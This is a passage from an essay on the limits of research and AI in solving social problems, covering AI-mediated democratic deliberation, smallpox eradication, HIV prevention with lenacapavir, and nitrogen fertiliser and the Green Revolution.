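Honesty alone would not solve this. Suppose the minimum that each of 100 homeowners would truly accept is between nothing and £10,000, with every amount equally likely. Their losses would total about £500,000. Paying everyone the highest minimum, which will usually be close to £10,000, would cost about £990,000. A project worth £700,000 to the developer would then fail, even though it could compensate every homeowner for their actual loss and leave £200,000 over. Krier suggests taxing people on the price they claim and making those who block a project repay what others lose. This would discourage bluffing, but it would also penalise someone who really does care that much about the view.

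### Whether people would accept the result

People might reject a compromise proposed by a machine even if it was the best one available. Levine fears that people will accept AI's answers because they are quick and cheap, and so lose the intrinsic value of making decisions themselves. In deliberative democracy, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes it, a collective decision is legitimate because of how people reasoned their way to it, and adding up their preferences correctly is not enough. Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, object to treating democracy's troubles as technical problems at all, much as Berlin did.

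People may be reluctant to let AI mediate. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports a study in which people were less willing to take part in a deliberation if AI would run it, especially if they already distrusted AI. The participants did not see what an AI mediator would write. People may also trust a machine too much. MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)* summarises a response to the Habermas Machine by Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg, who suspect that participants trusted the system because they misunderstood its design and thought it more objective than it was. The designers had chosen the voting rule and the training data, and other choices could have produced different statements.

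The American system for allocating donated kidneys shows why the process matters. In the early 2000s people objected that it might be unfair to older patients and overlooked how urgently some people needed a transplant. Doctors, patients and advocates argued over a replacement, and after 20 years they had a ten-variable formula that both medical staff and patient groups praised. An AI system could probably propose a similar formula in a day, but patients who moved down the list would have less reason to accept it than if their objections had helped to shape it.

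The best reply is that a machine can draft statements and leave the decision to people. The Habermas Machine already works this way, since participants criticise its statements and vote on them. They usually felt that they had influenced the outcome, and they almost never felt pressed to adopt a view. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* suggests also showing people the rankings the system predicts for them, so that they can correct its mistakes. For a town of 1,000 people, it proposes 100 virtual tables of ten, each with its own statement. The machine would combine these statements in two further rounds. Anyone could then check how their table's view had fared, but nobody knows whether the final statement would still have any substance.

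This reply assumes that people have time to take part. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that an AI mediator can handle thousands of opinions, but participants must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, which saves them time but removes them from the reasoning that was supposed to make the decision legitimate. The representatives may also agree more easily than the people they represent. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) repeated an experiment about principles of justice with AI agents in place of people, and 9 per cent of the AI groups failed to agree, compared with 21 per cent of the human groups. Delegation may therefore suit parking charges and noise limits better than questions of justice, where people are more likely to want a say themselves.

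## Smallpox and HIV: what research did for two diseases

People disagree about justice, but almost everyone wants to get rid of deadly diseases, so if research can solve any kind of problem outright, it should be this kind. Smallpox, the clearest success, killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century but has killed nobody since 1978. HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, has been much harder to stop. Researchers have found a drug that prevents nearly every infection, but only a small share of the people who need it have received it.

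### How smallpox ended

Smallpox caused a fever and a rash of blisters, and its severe form killed about three in ten of the people who caught it. The English doctor Edward Jenner showed in 1796 that infecting people with cowpox, a mild disease of cattle, protected them from smallpox. Europe and North America did not get rid of the disease until the 1940s, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Preventing Disease*. The World Health Organization (WHO) began an intensified campaign in 1967, more than 170 years after Jenner's discovery. Pfizer's *Smallpox Vanquished* estimates that there were still 10 to 15 million cases a year in 31 countries at that time.

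Two inventions made the smallpox vaccine easier to use in hot, poor countries. The first was a freeze-dried vaccine that lasted a month, whereas health workers had to use the older liquid version within 48 hours. The second was a needle with a forked tip that held a tiny drop of vaccine between its prongs. A vaccinator jabbed the skin several times with it, a technique anyone could learn in minutes. According to the National Library of Medicine, nearly every vaccination now worked, and workers could sterilise and reuse each needle up to 100 times.

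The campaign also needed a better plan. At first the WHO aimed to vaccinate at least 80 per cent of the people in each country. If each patient would infect five others in an unprotected population, making 80 per cent of people immune cuts that number to one, and the epidemic shrinks once immunity rises above that level. But vaccinators tended to reach the same easily reached places, and in a country the size of India the remaining 20 per cent was more than 100 million people.

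William Foege, an American doctor working in eastern Nigeria, was short of vaccine in late 1966 and found a method that needed less of it. He asked missionaries to report cases by radio, and his team then vaccinated the people around each case. This worked because smallpox patients rarely infected anyone before they were visibly ill, and then mostly infected people close to them. Vaccination within a few days of exposure could also prevent the disease. An outbreak died out if a team protected more than four of the five people each patient would have infected, even when most of the country was unvaccinated. Foege later concentrated the work in October, when smallpox was at its seasonal low and there were the fewest outbreaks to stop.

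The 21 countries in the western and central African programme included some of the world's poorest, but 17 were free of smallpox within two years. The last cases there came in 1970, and Brazil's came in 1971. Asia took longer. Bangladesh, which had just been through a war, had 225,000 cases and 45,000 deaths between 1972 and 1975. Staff there offered rewards for reporting cases and tracked how many infected villages they found within 14 days of the first rash. The last person to catch smallpox naturally was a hospital cook in Merka, Somalia, in October 1977. Two people in England caught it the next year after a laboratory accident.

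The campaign cost $23 million a year between 1967 and 1979, according to the Center for Global Development, an American research institute. The total was about $300 million, of which countries with smallpox paid two-thirds. Eradication is usually estimated to save the world more than $1 billion a year, so it repaid its cost in about four months. Every 26 days, the United States saves as much as it contributed in total, because it no longer has to vaccinate people or treat the disease. The Soviet Union proposed the campaign and gave most of the vaccine, and the United States was the largest donor. Both countries benefited, and neither gained at the other's expense, which helps to explain how the campaign survived the Cold War.

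In the terms of the clinic example, the dried vaccine and the forked needle moved the frontier, while Foege's method was more like the better timetable. An advanced AI system might well have thought of that method years earlier, since it required only facts about how smallpox spreads. But carrying it out in India took more than 100,000 health workers, who went from house to house looking for cases.

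### What people gave up

The smallpox vaccine contained a live virus, and it killed one or two of every million first-time recipients. Others suffered brain inflammation or severe skin infections. The United States had its last outbreak in 1949 but kept vaccinating children until 1972, so for two decades the vaccine killed several Americans a year while smallpox killed none. If the country had stopped vaccinating, a traveller could have brought the disease back. Eradication removed this trade-off because nobody needed the vaccine once the virus was gone.

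Smallpox still poses some risk because two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, keep the virus, and most people born since the 1970s have no immunity to it. They also have less protection against mpox, a related disease. Berlin's remark that every solution creates a new situation applies here, though this situation is far better than living with smallpox.

The campaign also used force. Lawrence Brilliant, an American doctor who worked on it in India, described a night raid in which a government vaccinator broke into Mohan Singh's hut. Singh chased him out with an axe, but doctors and policemen pinned Singh down and vaccinated him. Singh told them that only God could decide who fell ill and that he had a duty to resist. Then, since he had done his duty and they were guests, he offered them food from his garden.

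The historian Paul Greenough later documented other cases of intimidation in India and Bangladesh between 1973 and 1975, and warned that coercion can leave resentment that harms the next vaccination campaign. The doctors had an argument too, since one hidden case could restart an epidemic and kill people who had never refused anything. Singh's religious freedom conflicted with his neighbours' safety that night, and a safer vaccine would not have changed his mind. But the conflict ended with the disease, so his grandchildren can hold the same beliefs without being pressed to accept a smallpox vaccine.

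### Nelson's question

In 1977, the year of the last natural case of smallpox, the economist Richard Nelson published *The Moon and the Ghetto*. In it he asked why a country that could put people on the moon could not solve the problems of its poorest city districts, such as schools where children did not learn to read. One common answer was a lack of political will. Nelson thought that politics mattered, but also that practical knowledge had advanced much faster in some fields than in others. In *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited*, Nelson (2011) found the same pattern, with great progress against disease over two centuries but little in educating children.

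This answer differs from Fukuyama's view that everyone already knows what to do about city water. If Nelson is right about schools, nobody knows how to teach every child well, and even a government with plenty of money and no opponents would struggle. AI is best placed to help where knowledge is missing, but people have already spent a great deal on education research, and Nelson's point is that it has produced much less than medical research.

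Nelson and Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy, tried to explain the difference in a 2008 article in *Nature*. They proposed three rules for recognising when a technological fix is likely to work:

1. The technology itself must do most of the work of turning the problem into the solution.
2. People must be able to judge its effects by clear criteria that few of them dispute.
3. Research helps most when it improves a standard technical core that already exists.

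Smallpox vaccination passes all three. The vaccine produced immunity in a Somali village or a Swedish town, whoever gave it. Nobody disputed that fewer cases meant success. The researchers who developed the dried vaccine and the forked needle were improving a method that had worked since Jenner. It also helped that smallpox was easy to diagnose and had no animal host in which to survive, as the American Museum of Natural History's *The End of Smallpox* points out. One vaccination also gave protection for years.

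Sarewitz and Nelson contrast vaccination with teaching children to read. Both are important and have attracted much research, but ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* notes that reading has no method as effective as a vaccine. How well a reading scheme works depends on the teacher, the other children in the room and what happens at home. A scheme that succeeds in one school may fail in the next, and researchers then cannot easily tell whether the scheme or the school caused the failure. People also disagree about what they want from education, so they may still disagree about the value of a scheme that produces good test results.

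The contrast is somewhat oversimplified. Hill, in *Three rules for technological fixes*, summarises its main point as vaccines working everywhere, but a vaccine works only on people who receive it, and Mohan Singh had not wanted to be vaccinated. Research on reading has also produced some firm results, such as good evidence for systematically teaching children how letters stand for sounds. Even technologies that pass the first rule can have downsides, and Pielke, in *The Covid Vaccine and Learning to Love the Technological Fix*, observes that every technology that works has them, including vaccines.

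The rules are a better guide to the near future than to what is possible in principle. Before Jenner, smallpox had no safe and standard technical core either, so it would have failed the third rule. Sarewitz spoke of areas where research is unlikely to help much in the short or medium term. A proponent of advanced AI could answer that a system able to do decades of research quickly would shorten the wait. An AI tutor that taught well in any classroom might even play a role in reading like the vaccine's in smallpox. It would satisfy the first and third rules, while parents and governments could still disagree about what children should read.

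### Why HIV was harder

HIV lacks nearly every feature that made smallpox easy to find and stop.

| | Smallpox | HIV |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of infection | A rash, usually within about two weeks | Often none for years |
| When a patient can infect others | Almost only when visibly ill | Within weeks, and then for life without treatment |
| Recovery | Survivors became immune | The body does not clear the virus |
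| Vaccine | One, giving protection for years | None |

Foege's method fails against a disease like HIV. Someone with the virus may infect people in several towns over ten years before looking ill, and there is no vaccine to give those people. The virus changes quickly and attacks the immune cells that a vaccine would have to train.

Researchers did find treatments. According to Global Issues' *Decades of gains against AIDS could unravel as HIV funding dries up* (2026), 32.1 million of the 40 million people with HIV now take medicines that turn a fatal disease into a manageable one. When these medicines fully suppress the virus, they also stop people from passing it on through sex. But people with HIV have to take them for life, and UNAIDS, the United Nations agency for AIDS, reports 1.2 million new infections and 570,000 deaths in 2025 in *Global HIV response falters as reemergence looms*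 (2026).

Uninfected people can also take medicine, called pre-exposure prophylaxis or PrEP, to avoid catching HIV. The first PrEP pill, approved in the United States in 2012, works well for people who take it regularly, but many do not. They forget, tire of taking a drug when they feel healthy, or fear that a partner or parent will find the bottle and think they have HIV.

### The lenacapavir trials

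Lenacapavir, made by the American company Gilead Sciences, replaces the daily pill with injections under the skin of the abdomen every six months. The protection lasts that long because the body absorbs the drug very slowly. Lenacapavir attaches to the protein shell around the virus's genetic material and interferes with several stages of infection.

Gilead paid for two large trials. PURPOSE 1 enrolled sexually active young women aged 16 to 25 in South Africa and Uganda. The researchers randomly assigned two-fifths to lenacapavir, two-fifths to a newer daily pill and one-fifth to the standard daily pill. Everyone received injections and pills, but only one of the two contained a drug, so neither the women nor the staff who assessed them knew which drug each woman was getting. PURPOSE 2 compared lenacapavir with the standard pill among men, transgender people and non-binary people in seven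 countries, including the United States, Brazil and Thailand.

Neither trial had a placebo-only group, because it would have been unethical to leave people unprotected when an effective pill existed. The researchers instead used the people they tested while recruiting to estimate the infection rate without any drug, which is called the background incidence. Antibodies bind to HIV more tightly as an infection gets older, so a laboratory test can pick out recent infections. Suppose the test counts an infection as recent for half a year on average, and screening finds 12 recent infections alongside 1,000 uninfected people. That implies a background incidence of 24 infections per 1,000 people a year, or 2.4 per 100.

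| | People | Infections | Infections per 100 people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PURPOSE 1: lenacapavir | 2,134 | 0 | 0 |
| PURPOSE 1: newer daily pill | 2,136 | 39 | 2.02 |
| PURPOSE 1: standard daily pill | 1,068 | 16 | 1.69 |
| PURPOSE 1: background estimate | 8,094 screened | – | 2.41 |
| PURPOSE 2: lenacapavir | 2,179 | 2 | 0.10 |
| PURPOSE 2: standard daily pill | 1,086 | 9 | 0.93 |
| PURPOSE 2: background estimate | 4,634 screened | – | 2.37 |

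None of the women on lenacapavir caught HIV during PURPOSE 1, whereas about 47 would have at the background rate. In PURPOSE 2 the infection rate on lenacapavir was 96 per cent below the background rate and 89 per cent below the rate on the pill. The independent committees monitoring the data found the results so clear that both trials ended their blinded phase early, and participants could then choose lenacapavir. *Zero HIV Acquisitions With Twice‐Yearly Subcutaneous Lenacapavir for PrEP* (Kiwanuka, Malahleha and colleagues, 2026) reports no infections over a further 52 weeks among women from PURPOSE 1 who chose it.

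The background figure is an estimate from a different group of people, and people who join a trial may become more careful. The comparison with the pills does not have this weakness, because the trial assigned participants at random.

The most useful result for Nelson's question is the pills' poor performance among the young women. The infection rate on the newer pill was not clearly different from the background rate. Blood samples showed that most of the women took few of their pills, and those who took them more regularly were much less likely to become infected. The drug in the pill worked, but patients had to take it every day. The injection requires less of the patient, so it comes closer to satisfying Sarewitz and Nelson's first rule.

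Patients gave up little in exchange. In PURPOSE 1, 69 per cent of the women on lenacapavir had a reaction at the injection site, such as a lump, compared with 35 per cent of those given placebo injections. Only four women on lenacapavir stopped taking it because of these reactions. Patients also had to return to a clinic every six months, which is easier in a trial that counsels and reminds people than in an ordinary health service.

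### What the drug costs

Gilead set the American list price of lenacapavir at $28,218 a year. For poorer countries, it licensed six other manufacturers to make generic versions without paying royalties. The licences cover 120 countries, according to Indian Pharma Post's *Gilead delivers groundbreaking HIV prevention drug to Eswatini & Zambia*. The generics should cost eligible countries $40 per person a year from 2027, according to UNAIDS's *Ending AIDS starts with access* (2026).

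The price of lenacapavir greatly affects how many infections a health ministry can prevent. At the background infection rate in PURPOSE 1, giving the drug to about 41 women for a year prevents one infection. This costs about $1.2 million at the American list price and $1,640 at the generic price, not counting nurses and tests. Each prevented infection costs more where HIV is rarer. If only three people in 1,000 would catch the virus in a year, the generic drug costs more than $13,000 per infection prevented, so a country with a limited budget still has to decide whom to protect first.

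Charging rich and poor countries different prices is close to a Pareto improvement. Few patients in Zambia could have paid the American price, so Gilead loses little by letting someone else sell to them at $40. This works less well for middle-income countries. Brazil hosted part of PURPOSE 2, but Gilead has not licensed generic versions for sale there. UN India reports in a UNAIDS press release that Brazil is considering a compulsory licence, which would let other companies make the drug without Gilead's consent. Two goals conflict here, because a lower price would protect more Brazilians now, but the prospect of high prices helps persuade companies to pay for trials like these.

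### How many people have received it

Poor countries have often waited many years for new medicines, but the first deliveries of lenacapavir were fast. Health Policy Watch's *One Million More People to Get HIV ‘Miracle’ Drug Lenacapavir* reports that Eswatini received the drug in November 2025, five months after American regulators approved it for prevention.

The buyers were the American government and the Global Fund, an international organisation that funds work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. In April 2026 they raised their goal from two million people to three million by 2028, according to Reuters' *Global Fund expands commitment to improve access to HIV drug* (2026). UNAIDS estimates that 20 million people need some form of PrEP for it to have a real effect on new infections.

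Use of lenacapavir has grown quickly since then but is well behind plan. The Clinton Health Access Initiative (2026) counted just over 11,000 people who had received it in eight African countries by April, and projected more than 600,000 in ten countries by the end of the year. The number reached nearly 66,000 by July, according to aidsmap's *Nearly 200,000 lenacapavir shots given across Africa, but supply issues pose challenges*, and 175,000 in nine countries by October, according to UNAIDS. The October figure is 6 per cent of the 2028 goal and less than 1 per cent of the 20 million.

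Lack of demand does not seem to be the main reason. New starts fell in Eswatini and Mozambique because both countries were short of the drug. Eswatini set aside 10,000 doses for people due a second injection. Because the stock was fixed, like the clinic's hours, a dose that kept one person protected could not be used to start someone else. More supply eases that conflict, and it has begun to arrive. The Global Fund's *First Deliveries of Generic Lenacapavir for HIV Prevention Arrive in Countries* (2026) announced in November that Zambia had received the world's first generic doses, and that Uganda expected its own within days and Zimbabwe in early 2027.

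### Cuts in aid

Donors cut international HIV funding by 18 per cent in 2025, while the new drug, lenacapavir, was arriving. In the countries that reported to UNAIDS, about 446,000 fewer people got PrEP that year than in 2024. That drop is more than two and a half times the number of people who had received lenacapavir by October 2026.

| | Fall in PrEP use, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| Sex workers | 59% |
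| People who inject drugs | 58% |
| Transgender people | 23% |
| Gay men and other men who have sex with men | 17% |

Part of this was a choice about whom to help. In early 2025 the American government restricted its funding for PrEP abroad to pregnant and breastfeeding women. The number of condoms distributed worldwide also fell, from 3 billion to 2.7 billion, and circumcisions, which lower men's risk of infection, fell by 53 per cent in the countries where they matter most.

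Some governments could replace part of the money. In a June brief, UNAIDS (2026) found that countries had stepped in to keep treatment going but often did not give prevention the same priority. This is understandable, since patients who lose treatment are known people who will fall ill, while nobody can identify the people a missing injection would have protected. Prevention was already short of money. It received just 11 per cent of HIV spending in 2024, according to Global Issues' *‘Perilous moment’ threatens to reverse years of gains in HIV/AIDS response* (2026).

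Many of the affected countries cannot afford to spend much more themselves. Outside money pays for 80 per cent of the HIV response in Uganda and up to 98 per cent in Nigeria, and in many countries debt payments are two or three times what the government spends on health. UNAIDS estimates that funding in low- and middle-income countries is $4.3 billion short of what is needed.

### What more research could change

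With lenacapavir, patients no longer have to take a pill every day, but they still have to reach a clinic, take an HIV test and talk to a nurse about sex. In Kenya, health workers found that clinics were open when many sex workers were busy and that patients worried about being recognised. They responded by adding evening hours and mobile teams, and by sending people whom patients already trusted to bars and truck stops. This work depends on local knowledge and wages, and aid cuts have especially hurt the community groups that do it.

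Better drugs could reduce these costs further. In a small early trial published in 2025, a single injection of lenacapavir into muscle kept enough of the drug in the blood for about a year. If larger trials confirm that it protects people, they would need one visit a year instead of two. Cheaper manufacturing could bring the price below $40, though by then paying staff to give the injections may cost more than the drug.

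A cure or a vaccine would change much more. HIV survives treatment in resting immune cells, where medicines cannot reach it. A handful of people have lost the virus after stem cell transplants for cancer, but the procedure is far too dangerous and expensive for the other 40 million people with HIV. The obstacle to finding a safe method is a lack of knowledge, and proponents expect advanced AI to help most with this kind of problem.

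The present shortage of PrEP is mostly a different matter. A year of lenacapavir for 20 million people, at $40 each, would cost $800 million, less than a fifth of the funding gap. Delivery would add to that, but rich countries could pay for both without noticeable sacrifice. No one yet knows whether a much lower price will make donors more willing to pay. Generic lenacapavir costs about one seven-hundredth of the American list price, but the first doses arrived only in November 2026, well after donors had cut HIV funding, so 2027 will be the first real test.

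UNAIDS also blames laws that make gay men fear arrest when they seek care, and in 2026 it found such criminalisation increasing for the first time since it began keeping track. Governments often pass these laws because their voters want them, and cutting drug prices will not change that. A very long-lasting drug might help people avoid some of the danger, because they would need to visit a clinic less often.

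The smallpox campaign also needed money and willing governments, but only for about a decade. After that the disease was gone, and later budget cuts could not bring it back. Protection from lenacapavir wears off after six months, so someone has to agree every year to keep paying for it for each person at risk. A lasting vaccine or a cure would make HIV much more like smallpox in this respect, because donors would still have to agree to pay for it, but not indefinitely.

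## Nitrogen fertiliser and high-yield crops: hunger reduced at a new cost

Preventing hunger, like preventing HIV, takes work every year, because each harvest removes nitrogen from the soil and farmers have to replace it. In the twentieth century, chemists learned to make nitrogen fertiliser from air, and plant breeders developed crops that could use much more of it. Billions of people depend on the food grown this way, but the fertiliser also pollutes water and warms the climate, and the same chemistry is also used to make explosives.

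### Ammonia from air

Plants need nitrogen to make protein. Air is 78 per cent nitrogen, but plants cannot use this nitrogen because its atoms are tightly bound in pairs. Farmers used to rely on manure, on natural deposits such as Chilean saltpetre, and on beans and clover, whose roots house bacteria that split the pairs. Smil (2002) reports in *Nitrogen and food production* that Chinese farmers in the early twentieth century put about 50 kilograms of nitrogen on each hectare, which fed about 5.5 people on a diet with hardly any meat.

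The German chemist Fritz Haber patented a new source in 1908. His process combines nitrogen with hydrogen, which most factories now get from natural gas, to make ammonia:

N₂ + 3H₂ → 2NH₃

Heat and an iron catalyst make the reaction fast enough to be useful. But heat also tends to break the ammonia apart, so the factory keeps the gases under high pressure. Pressure favours ammonia because the reaction turns four molecules into two, which take up less space. Carl Bosch had the process working on an industrial scale by 1913, and it is now called the Haber-Bosch process.

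Traditional wheat and rice could not take full advantage of the new fertiliser because, with a lot of nitrogen, the tall plants grew heavy heads of grain and fell over. Shorter varieties with stiffer stems stayed upright and put more of their energy into grain and less into stalks (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, 2021, *Two Blades of Grass*). Norman Borlaug, who led a wheat-breeding programme in Mexico, took seeds of such varieties to India in 1963. By 1978 these varieties and their successors covered about two-thirds of the wheat land in India, Pakistan, Bangladesh and Nepal. This spread of high-yield crops through poor countries became known as the Green Revolution. Borlaug called the new varieties its catalyst and chemical fertiliser "the fuel that has powered its forward thrust".

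### How many people nitrogen feeds

Smil estimated that about 40 per cent of humanity depended on synthetic nitrogen at the end of the twentieth century. Fertiliser supplied about half the nitrogen crops received, and crops supplied about 85 per cent of the protein in people's food, directly or through animals.

He checked this against the farming of 1900, which fed 1.6 billion people from 850 million hectares with almost no synthetic fertiliser. The same methods on the 1.5 billion hectares that farmers cultivated in the 1990s would have fed about 2.9 billion, or 3.2 billion with grazing and fishing. That was only about half the people alive at the time, and they would have had to eat an almost vegetarian diet.

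Erisman (2008), in *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world*, put the share at 48 per cent in 2008, after allowing for some improvement in yields without the fertiliser. Other published estimates are similar, according to Our World in Data's *How many people does synthetic fertilizer feed?*

These figures do not mean that half of humanity would starve if farmers used less nitrogen fertiliser. Rich countries used 35 per cent of the total when Smil wrote, and he thought they could cut their use by half or more and still eat well, though with less meat and fewer exports. A critic writing for Resilience, a website about sustainability, objects that the estimates show only correlation, and that cheap food may itself have encouraged people to have more children. If so, a world without synthetic nitrogen might have had fewer people rather than more hunger. However, the best evidence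 on the Green Revolution suggests that higher yields led people to have fewer children.

### What the new crops did

Measuring the effect of better crops is difficult because countries that adopt them may be growing richer for other reasons. To address this, Gollin and colleagues used the dates on which international research centres first released high-yield varieties of each crop, which did not depend on any single country's prospects. The centres released the first such varieties of wheat in 1965, rice and maize in 1966, and sorghum and cassava in the 1980s.

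They first compared the yields of different crops within the same country and year, so that a drought or a new government affected all the crops compared. Before new varieties of a crop were released, its yield had followed the same trend as the others. Ten years after the release, its yield was 9 per cent higher relative to crops without new varieties, and after 40 years it was 75 per cent higher.

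They then combined these gains with each country's crop mix before 1965. If new varieties raise wheat yields by 60 per cent and millet yields by 10 per cent, a country that grew three-quarters wheat and one-quarter millet can expect a gain of 47.5 per cent, and a country with the opposite mix 22.5 per cent. If incomes then grow faster in the first country, but did not before 1965, the new crops are the likely reason.

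In 90 developing countries, the new varieties raised food-crop yields by an average of 44 per cent between 1965 and 2010, and by more once farmers moved land and labour to the improved crops. Gollin and colleagues estimate that a ten-year delay would have left average incomes in the developing world 17 per cent lower in 2010. They estimate that the population would also have been 223 million larger, because higher yields reduced birth rates more than death rates. Infant mortality fell, but richer parents had fewer children and kept them in school longer.

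One estimate is that incomes would have been about half as high without any Green Revolution. It assumes nobody else would have developed similar crops later, and it leaves out environmental damage.

Countries that depended on cassava, millet or sorghum, many of them in Africa, benefited later and less. For wheat, rice and maize, the international centres could start from good plants and a knowledge of their genes, because breeders in rich countries had worked on these crops for decades. This fits Sarewitz and Nelson's rule that research helps most where a technical core already exists. Being able to copy the seeds for free also helped, since farmers could save some of the harvest and pass it to neighbours, whereas patients cannot share an injection of lenacapavir.

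### What happens to the rest of the nitrogen

Most synthetic nitrogen used in farming does not end up in the food people eat. In 2005, farming used about 100 million tonnes of it, but people consumed only 17 million tonnes of nitrogen in crops, milk and meat, according to Erisman. Some of the rest turns back into harmless nitrogen gas, but much of it causes damage first.

Rain washes nitrate, a soluble form of nitrogen, into wells and rivers. The most heavily fertilised fields in Europe and the American Midwest can lose more than 50 kilograms per hectare a year this way, as much as the Chinese farmers in Smil's example once applied in total. The flow of nitrogen from land to coastal waters has doubled since pre-industrial times. There it feeds algae, and when the algae die, the bacteria that decompose them use up the oxygen. Fish then leave or suffocate, and the area becomes a dead zone.

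Soil microbes turn a little of the fertiliser into nitrous oxide, which has about 300 times the warming effect of carbon dioxide, according to the World Economic Forum (2018). If 1 per cent of the nitrogen in 100 million tonnes of fertiliser escapes as nitrous oxide, the gas warms the planet as much as about 470 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, or roughly 1 per cent of what people emit each year. The new crops also did best on irrigated land, and farmers in parts of northern India now pump groundwater faster than rain replaces it.

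Haber also wanted ammonia for explosives. When the Allies cut Germany off from Chilean saltpetre in the First World War, Germany used his process to replace it, which probably prolonged the war. Erisman links ammonia-based explosives to between 100 and 150 million deaths in twentieth-century armed conflicts. That figure probably overstates the harm, since armies would otherwise have used other explosives and weapons. Still, better chemistry does not stop a government that can make fertiliser from also making the raw material for bombs.

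### Whether higher yields save land

In the climate articles that Rhomrasi and colleagues searched, ending hunger often appeared to conflict with protecting land. Higher yields could ease that conflict by producing more food from the same fields. On Smil's figures, feeding six billion people on 1990s diets with the yields of 1900 would have taken about 3.75 billion hectares instead of 1.5 billion, a difference larger than the area of South America. Fertiliser accounts for only part of that saving, because better seed and machinery would have raised yields somewhat without it, and people short of food would have eaten less meat before clearing that much land.

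Borlaug argued that higher yields spare land. Critics reply that they also make farming more profitable, so farmers may clear more forest. Which effect is larger depends on how much more food people buy. If new seed raises yields by half everywhere, and cheaper food leads people to buy 20 per cent more, farmers need only 80 per cent of the old area (1.2 divided by 1.5). But if only one region gets the seed and can sell any amount at the world price, its farmers have no reason to use less land, and land that was too poor to farm becomes worth clearing.

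Gollin and colleagues found evidence for Borlaug's side. Land under food crops probably still grew in many countries, but by less than it would have without the new varieties. The effect on total cropland was smaller, since farmers also grow crops such as cotton. These are national averages that leave out effects through world trade, so a better crop could still have caused the loss of a particular forest. The new varieties seem to have eased the conflict between growing food and keeping land wild, while fertiliser worsened the conflict between food and clean water.

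### Less fertiliser and more grain in China

Much of the pollution could have been avoided without growing less food, because many farmers were using more nitrogen than their crops could absorb. Chinese farmers applied about 305 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare a year, more than four times the global average, partly because their government had promoted fertiliser for decades, according to ENN's *Decade long study helps 21 million Chinese farmers cut fertilizer use*.

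Cui Zhenling and colleagues at China Agricultural University tried to reduce this without lowering harvests. Between 2005 and 2015 they ran 13,123 field trials on maize, rice and wheat, as *Millions of Chinese farmers reap benefits of huge crop experiment* (2018) describes. They varied the seed, planting date, spacing, water and fertiliser, and used the results to write advice for each area. A typical recommendation was to plant more closely and apply more of the nitrogen late in the season, when the crop could use it.

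Cui, Zhang and colleagues report in *Pursuing sustainable productivity with millions of smallholder farmers* that 20.9 million farmers in 452 counties took the advice. Their yields rose by about 11 per cent, while their nitrogen use fell by 15 to 18 per cent. The extra grain and the saved fertiliser were worth $12.2 billion.

| | Usual practice | With the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen lost per tonne of grain | 6.0–6.4 kg | 4.5–4.7 kg |
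| Greenhouse gases per tonne of maize | 422 kg | 328 kg |
| Greenhouse gases per tonne of rice | 941 kg | 812 kg |
| Greenhouse gases per tonne of wheat | 549 kg | 434 kg |

Emissions per hectare fell by less, about 14 per cent for maize and 4 per cent for rice, because each hectare also produced more grain. Farmers who take advice may already be better farmers, which could explain part of the gain.

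These farms were below their frontier, like the clinic with the poor timetable, so both goals could improve at once. Such farms were common. Of the 8.6 million farmers the researchers surveyed, most had yields at least 10 per cent below what the advice could achieve, and some were 50 per cent below (Baillie, 2018, *Agricultural sustainability project reached 20.9 million smallholder farmers across China*).

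Getting the advice to farmers took more work than finding it. About 1,150 researchers trained 65,000 government farm advisers and 130,000 staff of agricultural companies, who worked with the farmers and designed fertilisers to suit local soils. Inhabitat, an environmental news site, puts the project's cost at $54 million, or about $2.60 per farmer. That is less than $300 for each adviser and company employee over the decade, so most of their wages must have been paid from other budgets. *Improving future agricultural sustainability by optimizing crop distributions in China* reports that the programme had massive support from government subsidies and policies. This may make it hard for other countries to copy.

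AI could make such advice cheaper to produce, as it has already done with weather forecasts for farmers. But Cui said the farmers were sceptical until the researchers gained their trust, and farmers may be slower to trust a phone app than a technician who comes back every month.

Once farmers follow the best advice, a further cut in nitrogen means less grain, so the conflict returns. *Smallholder farmers can achieve more sustainable wheat production* describes a later project in Quzhou County in which neighbours combined their small plots and farmed them in the same way. Wheat yields rose by 14 per cent and the crop took up nitrogen much more efficiently. The researchers recommended this method because farmers were more willing to adopt it than an alternative that did less environmental damage.

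### Each gain takes more research

The Green Revolution might suggest that more research will keep raising yields at the same pace. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, give reason to doubt this. They divide growth into two parts:

Growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

American yields of four major crops roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing by about 1.5 per cent a year, but the research behind this growth increased much faster. Research is measured here by the effective number of researchers, estimated by dividing research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers.

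| 1969 to 2009 | Increase in research on better seed | Fall in its productivity | Increase in research, including crop protection | Fall in its productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maize | 23-fold | 52-fold | 5-fold | 12-fold |
| Soybeans | 23-fold | 19-fold | 7-fold | 6-fold |
| Wheat | 6-fold | 12-fold | 2-fold | 4-fold |
| Cotton | 11-fold | 4-fold | 1.7-fold | None (it rose) |

By 2009 maize breeders were doing 23 times as much research on seed as in 1969, yet yields were growing less than half as fast.

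Part of this result depends on measuring progress in percentages. In an example from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, total American agricultural research stayed roughly constant between 1980 and 2008, while maize yields rose by a steady 1.5 bushels per acre each year. As yields grew from about 100 to 150 bushels, that yearly gain fell from 1.5 to 1 per cent. Bloom and colleagues would call this falling productivity, but others see constant research producing constant gains. The second view has some merit for hunger, because an extra tonne of grain feeds the same number of people whatever percentage increase it represents.

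Bloom and colleagues found that the productivity of seed research fell by about 6 per cent a year on average, so research effort must double roughly every 12 years to keep yields growing by a constant percentage. The number of human researchers cannot keep doubling for long, but many copies of an advanced AI could work on the research.

A rough calculation shows how much those copies might add. Yields grew by 1.5 per cent a year while research productivity fell by 6 per cent, so suppose that each 1 per cent rise in yields makes the next one 4 per cent harder to find. If R is research effort and Y is the yield, both compared with today, then yields grow by 1.5 per cent × R/Y⁴ a year. After t years:

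Y = (1 + 0.06 × R × t)^(1/4)

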